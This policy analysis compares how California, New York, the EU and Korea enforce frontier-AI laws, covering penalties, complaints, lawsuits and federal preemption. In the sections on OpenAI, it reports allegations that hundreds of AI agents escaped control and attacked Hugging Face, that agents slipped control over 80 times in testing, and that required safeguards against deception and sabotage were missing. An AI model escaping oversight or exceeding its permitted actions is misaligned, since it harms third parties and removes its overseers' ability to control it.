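Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and must sue to get them. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but can't fine anyone. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, report that the Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

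New York divides the work between two new teams. The Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit called ASSET on 17 November 2026 and was still hiring for it, EconoTimes reports. ASSET will bring lawsuits over frameworks, reports and false statements. DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services, handles registration and incident reports. It got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

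DIGIT's most important power may be rulemaking. It can add reporting and publication requirements, as Morrison Foerster notes, so developers' duties in New York could grow without a new law.

The penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act for failing to publish documents or file reports don't apply to smaller frontier developers. A lab with $20 million in revenue must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but neither law sets a fine if it doesn't. California's Attorney General might still sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice.

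Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT can demand documents from a company, send officials to its premises and order it to stop or correct a violation. The ministry can act on its own suspicion or on a report.

### Complaints and private lawsuits

Anyone in the EU who has grounds to think a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The Act also lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. The Berlin start-up could do this if the lab withheld its model documentation.

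The EU AI Act doesn't give individuals a general right to sue for damages, though national law may. Approved consumer organisations can bring collective actions when a breach harms consumers. A collective action could suit a case in which thousands of people talked to an undisclosed bot but none lost enough to sue alone.

Members of the public can report incidents but can't sue a developer for breaking SB 53 or the RAISE Act. SB 53 does let certain employees sue if a frontier developer punishes them for reporting a catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act has no such protection, although New York's Attorney General runs a portal for whistleblowers in the technology industry.

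In Korea, people can report a suspected violation to the ministry, but the AI Basic Act does not give them the right to sue the company. They would have to sue under privacy law or general civil law.

### One developer under four laws

Consider a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. For most breaches of its transparency duties, the EU AI Act sets the maximum at €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher:

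0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

| Law | Maximum for this developer | Duties that the penalty covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €600 million | Notices, marks and labels under Article 50; documents, training summaries and safety duties for general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Publishing and sending required documents, reporting incidents, making no false statements, following its own framework |
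| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as in California |
| New York RAISE Act, registration | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of DIGIT's costs | Filing a current disclosure statement |
| Korea AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Giving advance notice of generative or high-impact AI, appointing a domestic representative, obeying the ministry's orders |

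The 3 percent limit also covers the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, once those rules apply.

These are maximums, and a first offence would normally cost less, but the laws would still affect the same company differently. The developer takes in about €2.3 million an hour, enough to pay the EU's maximum fine in 11 days, California's in less than half an hour (if a dollar is worth about a euro) and Korea's in about 30 seconds.

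If skipping a promised safety test let the developer release a model a week early, the extra sales could easily exceed $1 million. The state penalties alone are a weak deterrent for a company this size. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws may deter it more.

The total penalty depends on how courts count violations. A developer could be fined up to $3 million for three violations in California and up to $7 million in New York, where the maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer has five models and doesn't follow its framework for any of them, it is unclear whether that counts as one violation or five.

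The original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The chapter amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

The EU has further penalties. Giving the AI Office misleading information can cost 1 percent of turnover, or €200 million here. The AI Office can also charge a company for each day that it refuses an inspection or ignores an order, up to 5 percent of average daily turnover:

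0.05 × (€20 billion ÷ 365) ≈ €2.7 million a day

Smaller companies get the lower of the two limits instead of the higher one. For the Berlin start-up, with revenue of about $2 million, the limit is 3 percent of revenue, or around $60,000. The Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, which EU law calls small mid-caps.

The Omnibus may also close a gap in the right to an explanation. The Act sets no maximum fine for a deployer that ignores Article 86, but the AI Office can fine companies it supervises for breaking any provision. If a lab used its own system to reject job applicants and refused to explain why, it could be fined up to the 3 percent limit once the right applies. The Madrid bank would not face that fine because national authorities supervise it.

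### Korea's grace period

The duties in Korea's AI Basic Act already apply, but the ministry is holding off on most fines for at least a year from 22 January 2026. During this period it plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights.

Even after the grace period, many violations won't lead straight to a fine. The ministry can fine an operator at once for failing to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI. But if the operator fails to label a realistic deepfake, the ministry must first order it to fix the problem and can fine it only if it disobeys, by which time the deepfake may have spread widely.

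### The allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both the accusation and the company's denial. OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The company's framework called for extra safeguards on such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

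OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear and OpenAI hadn't followed it.

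Vague promises are hard to enforce, but OpenAI could have corrected its framework before releasing the model and published a justification, as SB 53 requires for material changes. Instead, it explained what it had meant only in the safety report released with the model. A court might well hold a developer to the framework's published text.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced an SB 53 case over the release.

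The watchdog's September complaint looks stronger. Forlini reports that it concerns a commitment in OpenAI's SB 53 framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It again said that it had complied, and pointed to the assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project don't cover loss of control.

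OpenAI could argue that it had promised to assign the tiers, not to publish them. That would be a poor defence for loss of control, because SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a summary of the assessment if it did one, and not doing one would have broken its own framework. This complaint has not led to an announced penalty either.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, apparently without using SB 53. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists the claims in the suit and doesn't include SB 53 either.

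According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI allegedly missed earlier signs that agents had escaped and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

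OpenAI responded that every major lab has identified the same problem and that the company had cooperated with the Attorney General (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta had good reason to use general laws, since SB 53 didn't cover the attack. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements to consumers, and the nuisance claim lets the state ask a court to stop dangerous testing, which SB 53 doesn't restrict.

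The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If any of those policies were in its SB 53 framework, breaking them could also violate that law. When Bonta's office announced a subpoena to OpenAI, it said it was also monitoring other AI companies' compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

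### Enforcement elsewhere

New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until January 2027, so there have been no cases under it.

In the EU, the AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August. A first fine could take much longer than four months. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X in December 2023 and did not fine it until December 2025. The AI Office must publish its decisions on AI systems, including the company's name and any penalty, so outsiders will be able to track those decisions.

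### What preemption means

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, state laws that conflict with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. If it did so for frontier AI, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could become unenforceable. American companies with customers in Europe and Korea would still have to follow the laws there.

Congress has already declined twice to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. That autumn, supporters tried to put a similar provision into the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected, arguing that AI poses risks, especially to children, and that states must be free to respond (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress passed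 the defence bill without the provision.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with that policy. It told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

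A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 remains in force and the order doesn't excuse developers from complying with it. To block the law, the task force has to persuade a court, for example by arguing that the state is unconstitutionally burdening trade with other states. The Supreme Court took a narrow view of that argument in 2023, when it upheld California's standards for pork from pigs raised elsewhere.

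### Lawsuits over free speech

Companies can also challenge state laws in court. In late 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak and the Fifth Amendment by taking its trade secrets. Simpson writes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026.

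A court refused to block AB 2013, California's data disclosure law, and xAI appealed. In July 2026, California told the appeals court that the law covers only commercial speech because it requires disclosure of facts that help consumers choose a product (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). Courts usually give the government more room to require such disclosures.

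Neither case concerns SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but Sokhansanj warns that opponents could use the same arguments against other state and federal transparency laws. Safety frameworks may be more vulnerable than data summaries because they contain a company's judgements about risk as well as facts. In 2024, the same appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social networks to report how they define categories such as hate speech. The state could reply that a framework describes how a company tests its own product, which is closer to ordinary safety information.

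Winning a free speech challenge to a state disclosure law wouldn't necessarily help a company that wants a single national rule. The First Amendment limits Congress too, so the same ruling could make a federal disclosure law harder to write.

### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Three drafts from 2026 would combine federal safety rules with limits on state laws.

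Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* summarises its main terms, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that it does too little about advanced AI. Senate negotiators were working on a second bill in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic wrote a third and circulated it privately until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

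| Draft | Federal rules | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| House, June | Large developers must address and disclose catastrophic risks | For three years, no state laws "targeting the development of AI models" |
| Senate, September | AI companies have a duty of care, and the government can block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic, October | The government can block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |

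Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, partly because it would not require model evaluators to be licensed. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The House draft's ban would probably cover the state rules on safety frameworks and on models used only inside a company. It is less clear whether the rules requiring transparency reports "target development", since developers must publish those reports only when they release a model. California's watermarking law and the companion chatbot laws would be more likely to survive because they regulate finished products. The lawsuit against OpenAI would also be more likely to survive because it rests on laws that apply to every business.

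Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill by mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported one.

### One national rule or many state rules

Supporters of preemption argue that a company shouldn't have to follow fifty versions of the same rule. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation and that the most restrictive states shouldn't set national policy. There is also a democratic argument for preemption, since a model trained in San Francisco can harm people in Ohio, who have no vote in California.

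The federal government, unlike the states, can also compare a developer's claims about biological weapons with classified information and negotiate with other countries.

The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is fairly weak for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. New York copied most of California's text, and the remaining differences, such as deadlines and registration, cost little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The complaint will become stronger if other states write their own versions. Illinois has already added independent audits, and *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) now compares three state laws.

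Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. Governor Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". States can also try out different rules before Congress chooses one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices while officials check their claims, and that the results can inform federal policy. This argument depends on officials checking those claims, which California has only begun to do.

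Supporters and opponents of preemption could agree on a federal minimum that lets states add stricter rules, but that wouldn't give companies the single rulebook they want. A single national rule would be easier to defend if it were at least as strict as the state laws it replaced and a well-staffed agency enforced it. Overriding the state laws first and writing the federal rules later would leave the public without even the documents that developers publish now.
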